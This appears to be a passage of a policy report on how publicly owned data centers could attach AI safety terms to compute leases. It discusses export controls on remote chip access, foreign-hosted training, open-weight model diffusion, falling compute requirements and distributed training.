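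Law has influenced what chip plants do more than public shareholdings have. American export controls barred TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2024, after researchers found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the customer that had ordered a matching chip. A plant can therefore cut off a customer over where its chips end up, but it cannot tell what the final user computes, so it could not check a developer's notice of a training run or a safety test.

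### Extra capacity for self-hosting companies

Companies that run their own data centers also rent compute when those data centers are full. At the price per chip in Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, Google's rent of $920 million a month would cover about 240,000 of SpaceX's chips. Google could replace the rented chips by taking compute away from advertising, cloud customers and other uses. In December 2025 those uses had computing power equal to about 1.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Replacing the rented chips would take 13 percent of that if each were equal to an H100, or about a third if they were all Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

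A public fund in SpaceX's position would therefore have some leverage over Google, because taking a third of the compute from profitable services would be expensive. The lease could reasonably require Google to report large training runs on the fund's chips and to protect any model it stored there. Google would be much less likely to accept rules for the far larger amount of compute it owns. It could also keep its most sensitive training on its own campuses and use the rented chips only to serve customers, in which case it would have no training runs to report under the lease.

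Meta may depend more on outside suppliers. Its cloud deals could pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents once they are fully running. A fund that won a quarter of that business would supply about 160,000, equal to 16 percent of what Meta's lab used in December 2025. Workload-only terms would then apply to some frontier work that a public owner could not otherwise influence. Meta would probably leave when its own new data centers opened, so the fund should keep its terms light enough for Meta to tolerate and ask for them before delivery, when Meta most needs the chips.

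Meta could also rent out data center capacity, as SpaceX does. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (July 2026) described talks between Meta and Anthropic. When self-hosting companies rent out capacity they don't need, labs have more alternatives if they dislike a public fund's terms. A company that is short of chips one year may have spare ones the next, so a public fund's customer could become its competitor.

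## Development hosted in other countries

Foreign-hosted development is AI development on hardware outside the country whose public fund sets the terms. Whether a lease affects a lab depends mainly on who owns the hardware the lab uses, and much less on where the lab is headquartered.

| Situation | Example | Terms that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic lab works abroad | Tern AI trains a model in Finland | Company-wide terms, and terms on any model Tern later brings to the fund's cluster |
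| A foreign lab rents from the fund | A Chinese company leases the fund's chips through a subsidiary in Singapore | Every term in the lease |
| A foreign lab uses foreign hardware | A Chinese company trains a model in China | None |

A foreign tenant that needs the fund's chips has the same reason to keep to the lease as a domestic one, but damages are harder to collect from it because its money and models may be in a country whose courts won't enforce the claim. The fund should therefore keep the deposit in its own country and have the parent company sign the lease, since a subsidiary that only rents servers has little to lose.

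### Where the chips are

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which put China second with about 15 percent. Epoch AI's data covered only a minority of the world's clusters.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts all data centers, including those that do no AI work. Its figures are for the end of 2026.

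| Region | Data center capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW | 50% |
| China | More than 24 GW | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 GW | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 GW | 13% |
| Latin America | About 2 GW | 2% |

The Chinese figure is the least certain, since published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

An American fund would have most frontier training within its own borders, but a European fund would not. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI cluster.

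The same analysis ranks countries by how profitable a data center would be there. The United States and the United Arab Emirates come first, mainly because large projects open soonest there, and Germany comes last because its projects take longest. Land and labor costs matter little, since most of the money goes to computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere. A one-year delay would be enough to drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

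These results suggest that moderate safety terms would not drive many data centers abroad. A company would lose money by moving to a country where building takes a year longer, unless the terms cost it more than the delay. But if another country could offer a finished site just as soon, even a small burden might be enough to make the company move.

### Chinese developers on foreign chips

Chinese labs are the clearest example of developers that do important work outside their own country. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, so many Chinese companies rent them in other countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that rented foreign capacity makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of this demand for foreign capacity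 is in Southeast Asia.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (Caijing, 2026) reports, citing people in the industry, that Chinese companies commonly compromise by training models abroad and running them in China, since less powerful chips are good enough for running them. It also describes a July 2026 accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the Chinese lab Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in several evaluations, so renting chips abroad in this way can support work near the frontier.

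ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British company that also has contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft. ByteDance rented them through a subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025 (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale's leases to Chinese companies are now worth about $3 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one of these leases, Tencent will use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s.

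If a Norwegian public fund had owned the chips that ByteDance rented, it could have required ByteDance to give notice of training runs, even though Norway otherwise has little influence over the company. ByteDance might well have agreed, because it could not buy the same chips for use in China.

### American law on remote access

For years American export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that the agency repeated this advice in 2014. Since then the government has tried several ways to control such rentals.

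| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed customer-identification rule, January 2024 | Make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and report some large training runs | No final rule is known |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Warn suppliers that they may need a license if they know their chips will train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence | Issued |
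| BIS guidance, May 2026 | Confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to receive advanced chips | Issued |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power to control access to American technology over a network | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |
| BIS interim rule, November 2026 | Require a license for chips in any data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |

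The 2024 proposal came closest to the identity checks and notice term in Tern's lease. It grew out of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, as Heim and Egan (2023) explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A 2021 order still provides a basis for the identity checks but not for the training reports.

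According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the May 2026 guidance confirmed that the licensing requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license to receive an advanced chip, but the guidance did not stop it from renting one from Nscale.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

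Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that controls the chips instead of the rental. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centers and also applies if a data center takes on such customers later. Companies already renting out this computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

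The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation), or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far more customers than Tern's notice term would.

Chipmakers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A public fund in Malaysia that wants to build its own cluster therefore needs the US government's permission, while Amazon can import the same chips without a license.

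The rule makes it much harder for a public compute provider outside the United States to rent to some of the foreign labs with the strongest reasons to accept safety terms. In 2023, Heim and Egan opposed a general ban on such rentals because a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can monitor its customers and cut them off. They expected a ban to push Chinese customers toward less regulated countries and speed up China's own chip industry.

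The case for the ban is that it slows Chinese labs. Garcia Herrero reports that leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100, and expects the loss to affect mainly training. This may well delay dangerous capabilities, but a foreign data center owner's rental terms won't cover any training that continues on Chinese hardware. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could combine the two approaches by licensing a rental only if the tenant accepts notice and testing terms, though it is not known to have done so.

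### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In May and June 2021, the Chinese government shut down Bitcoin mining nationwide. In Bitcoin mining, computers compete to earn new coins by repeating a simple calculation. The shutdown offers a rare chance to measure how quickly computing work can leave a large host country.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, tracks where mining takes place. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Several large pools gave the center the locations of the internet addresses that connected to them. Together, these pools had well under half of the world's mining power, and the center assumed the rest was distributed in the same way.

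| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The shares exaggerate how much mining moved. If China's 46 percent had disappeared and nobody else had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 17 to about 31 percent. Total computing power is a better guide. The Cambridge researchers found that it fell by 38 percent in June, then rose by 20 percent over July and August, recovering about a third of the loss. The network passed its old peak around December, though some of that growth came from new machines rather than ones that had left China.

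China's share then jumped from zero to 22 percent in September. The researchers thought it unlikely that so much mining had restarted in a month. They concluded that many miners had probably kept mining behind foreign internet addresses and later became less careful about hiding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China was again the third-largest mining country, with about 14 percent of the total.

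Frontier training would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. A typical mining machine in 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms, used about 3 kilowatts and could work independently of other machines over a slow internet connection. An owner could put a few hundred in a shipping container and restart them anywhere with cheap power. Tern's training run needs 50,000 chips in one place, with fast links between them, elaborate cooling and more than 50 megawatts. A large cluster is also harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, though its owner may be able to hide who is using it.

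But a lab can move without shipping its chips. It can copy a half-trained model to a foreign data center within hours and continue training there, if a suitable cluster is available. Chinese firms began contacting foreign data centers to reserve capacity before BIS published the American rule, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). A fund that announced strict terms a year in advance would also give its tenants time to reserve capacity abroad.

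China's mining ban was also much harsher than the terms of a lease. Miners had to leave, hide or close, whereas a lab that dislikes a notice term can still comply with it. The ban therefore suggests how fast work can move under extreme pressure, but not how many labs would leave over safety terms.

### Common terms among public owners

Public owners in several countries could agree to put the same terms in their leases, so that a lab that moved from one participating country to another would face the same rules. Five funds with about 147,000 H100-equivalents each could together reach the 12 percent coverage in the earlier example.

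Each fund's managers and the government that owns the fund would have to agree. A government may refuse because data centers bring in a lot of money. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, much of it dependent on Chinese demand. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent, and possibly as much as 63 percent, of working capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. A country that depends on this demand would hesitate to adopt terms that might lead tenants to move to a neighboring country.

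These governments have nevertheless gone along with the American rule. Malaysia told its data centers to comply (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*) and is considering a law that would make operators disclose their chip imports. Indonesia has promised to enforce the rule (曾磊, 2026, *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响*). Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

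But Washington can cut off other countries' chips, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against those that tolerate evasion. A group of public data center owners could not make such threats. It would have to rely on the savings from sharing a single set of tests, or on a shared fear of dangerous AI, as the nuclear suppliers relied on a shared fear of weapons.

The most useful members may be the hardest to recruit. The United Arab Emirates can open large sites quickly and attract labs on its own, so joining would mostly limit its freedom to undercut the group. China has more than a fifth of the world's data center capacity, and its government would probably not let foreign data center owners write rules for its labs. The American-led Pax Silica grouping, which Japan, Australia and Singapore have joined or discussed joining, could be a place to negotiate, but it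 doesn't include China.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger system that would track chips worldwide and block training runs above a limit. The paper does not assume that governments already have the political will to create it. Common lease terms would require less political will, since a few owners could start using them without a treaty.

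### Conditions on exported chips and joint sites

The United States could attach safety terms to American chips. Unlike the terms of a lease, these would apply to foreign labs using those chips in foreign data centers.

The US government has come close to this before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered large clusters to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. JD Supra describes an exception under which some buyers in 18 listed places would have had to certify that they would not give anyone outside the list access to their chips, even through a cloud service. Companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally abolished it in November 2026.

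The American agreements with Gulf states are more promising because the hosts want something very large in return. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan to allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). If those were all GB300s, one year's imports would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, or a fifth of what the five frontier labs used at the end of 2025. A public fund, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, already has a stake in G42, the company building the campus.

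The US government, the Emirati government, G42 and the labs that rent there would all have to accept a safety term. The two governments were still working out security measures in July 2025, and the conditions made public since then concern theft, diversion to China and reporting. None is known to require testing tenants' models. The Emirati government might object to American inspectors on its territory, and the US government might not want to slow American companies' work there. Egan also warns that too many restrictions could push partners toward other suppliers.

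Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and giving other partners less powerful clusters. If the US government followed this advice, publicly owned data centers in the Gulf would mostly host inference, and a contract term on training runs would rarely apply. A contract term on testing models would still be useful, because labs would run their finished models there.

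Conditions also weaken if a country can buy chips outright. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began considering sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Once a Chinese company owns such a chip, the seller can't use a lease to ask what the company trains on it.

### Buying capacity abroad

A fund could also buy data centers where the labs already work. A European fund that owned a cluster in Texas would be an ordinary landlord to the labs there and could use all the terms in Tern's lease. It might have more legal freedom than a fund owned by Texas, because the constitutional limits on American governments don't apply to a foreign landlord.

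The host government would have to allow the purchase. A US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security can recommend that the president block one, and it would look closely at a foreign state that wanted training notices and model tests from American labs. Other countries have similar reviews. A host might approve the investment only if the fund gave up its access to information about tenants, in which case the fund would collect rent but could not check whether tenants followed the terms. Having a body in the host country run the tests could make approval easier, since the fund would then receive only a summary.

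Any co-owner would also have to agree, and might refuse for fear of losing customers. A fund that needs control over the lease would therefore have to buy a majority stake or negotiate a veto at the start.

Norway's oil fund is not allowed to invest in Norway, so it could more easily buy infrastructure abroad. Its rules allow it to own property in other countries, which might include a data center building, but it would probably need new authority to own chips. Norwegian politicians might ask why the country was spending its savings on American data centers, when the argument for investing in AI infrastructure has so far been that it would bring the industry to Norway.

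A fund also depends on the host government's goodwill for as long as it owns a site abroad. The government could order the fund to keep serving a lab that the fund wanted to suspend, or to hand over its usage records. A deposit held outside the host country would let the fund impose a financial penalty even if it could not switch off the chips.

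## Open-weight models and falling compute needs

An infrastructure owner can set terms for an open-weight model only until the developer publishes the weights. After that, anyone can download them and run them on other machines, and nobody can recall the copies. A given level of ability also takes less compute to reach each year, so a lease that requires notice of very large training runs will miss more and more of the models with that ability.

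### The life of an open-weight model

Modified copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared less than two weeks after its launch. Moonshot launched the model as an online service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI, tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Neither body could have delayed the publication of the weights if the result had been worse.

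On July 27 LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running models, reported that it had already modified K3. It added a small set of new parameters and trained only those, a method called LoRA. A 12-hour training run raised the model's score on a school mathematics contest from 43.3 to 76.7 percent.

| Stage | What a public owner can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require notice and security from a tenant | Set terms for a developer that trains elsewhere |
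| Publication | Require a tenant to have the model tested first | Undo the release |
| Modification | Apply its terms to customers who modify the model on its chips | Stop anyone from modifying a copy elsewhere |
| Use | Refuse to host the model | Recall copies or see how others use them |

A model needs a separate test before publication, even if testers have already examined it as an online service. A lab that hosts its own model can filter answers, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publication permanently removes these options, and that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If Tern AI planned to publish a model, the testers should remove its refusals before measuring what it can do.

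A lease could also require a lab to remove dangerous material from its training data. Moonshot did this voluntarily for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. According to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from two stages of training, and the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits (code that attacks a software flaw) fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. That is a modest reduction, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the published model matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks. Deleting data may not be enough, so the lease should limit what the finished model can do.

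The fund also has to act before the upload, which may take only minutes. If Tern published a model without the required test, the fund could take money from Tern's deposit, but the model would stay public.

### Hardware for running and modifying a model

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each piece of text. Even the compressed version, at about 1.4 terabytes, is far too big for an ordinary home computer (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), but the model doesn't need a large data center. SGLang's *Kimi K3* lists several suitable setups for K3, which is the same size, including 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips, 16 H200s or 32 H100s. It also lists Huawei's Chinese-made Ascend chips, so American control over Nvidia's exports would not stop people from running the model.

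The cloud company Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for a machine with eight B300s, or about $3,500 for a weekend and $630,000 for a year. A public cloud could refuse to offer K3, but the customer would only need to find eight chips elsewhere. If the fund rented out bare machines, a customer could load the model without telling the fund, and power readings would not show which model was running.

Light modification can take even less computing power. The developers of KTransformers, a software tool, report fine-tuning a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters on two to four gaming graphics cards, provided the computer has enough ordinary memory. The fine-tuning changed, for example, the model's style of dialogue and its answers to medical questions. Heavier retraining like LMSYS's needs data center chips, though LMSYS trained its model on the same chips that generated the model's practice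 answers.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, by late 2027 a home computer could do much of what K3 does.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by counting the days since a closed model first scored at least as well as the open one. Using this method, Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The gap grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

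Other evaluators found somewhat longer gaps, particularly for hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

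| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |

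Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models at hacking. Its December evaluation suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing, since K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after the closed model it matched.

An overall score can hide large differences between skills. On one coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. But on a test of rebuilding whole programs, PyTorchKR reports that K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real gap is longer.

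Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, and the American startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Few of the leading publishers are likely to rent computing power from a public fund, because Amazon and Meta own huge numbers of chips and American rules make it harder for Chinese labs to rent abroad.

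Public owners sometimes publish models themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. An owner like that could apply its own tests before publication without persuading a tenant to do so.

### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a later developer can reach an old result with fewer operations. If the saving is constant, the compute needed after *t* years is

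C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute the result first took and g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. With g = 3, a result that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. Tern's 50,000 chips would need 58 days for the original run and just over two days for the later one.

The best-known estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and about 150 at the fast end.

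| Halving time | g | Compute needed three years later for a 10^26 result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The estimate measures how well models predict text, so the rate for a skill such as hacking may differ. It also predates most of the reinforcement learning that labs now use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past gain came from methods that save more compute as models get larger. Small developers may therefore have gained less than the average. A value of 3 is reasonable for planning, but a fund should check that its terms would still work at 2 or 5.

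Suppose a fund wants notice of every model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the fund would have to lower its threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then the clause would cover a company that trained a model on about 1,300 H100s for 12 weeks.

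But frontier training runs are getting larger. Ansari's hardware study cites an estimate that their compute doubles about every six months, and a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. A single threshold can't both rise to stay focused on the few largest developers and fall to stay tied to a particular ability. The fund could use a high threshold for advance notice and a separate trigger, such as a score on a hacking test, for abilities that testers already know to be dangerous.

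A threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes capable models. Epoch AI estimates that eight open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below even the EU's threshold. The eight include models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate for the closed model GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25. Tern's notice clause would not have applied to any of these models.

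Models of the same ability can also differ a lot in training compute. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. Three months of general progress can't explain a difference that large. The companies used different designs and data, and a later developer can also train its model on an earlier model's answers.

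Kimi K3 is bigger, but its training compute may still fall below 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 in the main stage of training. With 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25.

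Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A tenant could do the same with someone else's published model and might argue that only its own additional operations count. The lease should therefore also count the operations used to train the original model.

### Training across many small sites

Distributed training lets distant sites train one model together by exchanging results much less often than the chips in a single cluster do. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue training from the combined model. An ordinary internet connection can be enough if the sites exchange data rarely and compress it well.

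In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in several countries. Each site took 100 steps between exchanges. The chips spent about 83 percent of the time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the sites were in the United States. They spent most of the remaining time waiting for data.

The largest training run over the public internet that developers had described by spring 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a two-hundredth of Tern's reporting threshold and a thousandth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10^26. The chips lost only about 6 percent of their time to communication. That figure excludes any loss from combining results less often,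 which can make a model learn less from each operation.

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. If runs kept growing at that rate, a run would reach 10^26 operations around the end of 2029. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest a fund has a few years before volunteers or small companies could train a model that large over the internet.

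A well-funded lab could try sooner by splitting a run among cloud providers, none of which would see an unusually large cluster. Ansari notes that software for recognising training is less accurate when a run is split this way. The lab would still need about 34,000 H100s, or 4,300 eight-chip machines, to perform 10^26 operations in 12 weeks, even if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency. Providers that shared usage totals through an auditor could find a customer that large.

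### Whether compute remains a point of control

Ansari's inference study cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models have already made control through infrastructure partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, expand a smaller one, or spend more compute on each answer. A published model makes the first three much easier.

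Hacking with open models costs too little for a public owner of data centers to prevent it by controlling access to large clusters. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each, the price of 14 hours on the Runpod machine. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

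The argument that compute will remain a point of control also starts from falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms let more people reach an existing level of ability, but also let the companies with the most compute go further. Those companies will usually discover dangerous new abilities first. Terms imposed on frontier labs would then give governments and defenders time to prepare before open models catch up.

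If testers had found a dangerous hacking ability in the June model at its release, for example, software companies would have had about five months to fix the flaws it could exploit before K3.1 Pro matched it. Testing before release would have given them more time. The security terms in a lease also protect this head start, because a thief who published a frontier lab's weights would end it immediately.

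Large-scale use also takes a lot of compute, even if the weights are free. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it didn't have enough computing capacity. The best rate LMSYS achieved with K3 was 2,808 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, an eight-chip machine could support about 450 AI agents each producing 50 tokens a second, and a million such agents would need about 18,000 chips.

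These two positions are compatible for many risks. Lease terms come too late to prevent harm that someone can do with one copy of a model that is already public, but an owner of large clusters still has some influence when the harm requires the newest model or a very large number of copies. The evidence from 2026 supports using lease terms to gain several months at the frontier, but gives little reason to expect them to keep an ability out of circulation permanently.

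That judgement would change if the gap fell to a few weeks, or if a distributed run came close to frontier size. It also depends on how far extra inference can make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Ansari suggests that heavy inference might cut the training needed for some abilities from 10^26 operations to 10^24. If this worked for most dangerous tasks, anyone with an open model and some money could catch up with the frontier immediately.

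AISI's tests suggest that giving an open model more inference doesn't always work. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Repeating such tests with much larger budgets would show whether more inference gets an open model past the point where it stalls, and how many chips that takes.

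If running a model takes thousands of chips, cloud owners could notice the customer, though less easily than they notice a large training run. Copies of a model can work on separate machines with little contact between them, so a customer could rent a few machines from each of many providers. A public fund could check large inference customers on its own chips, but it would need other providers to make the same checks to find a customer that had spread its work among them.
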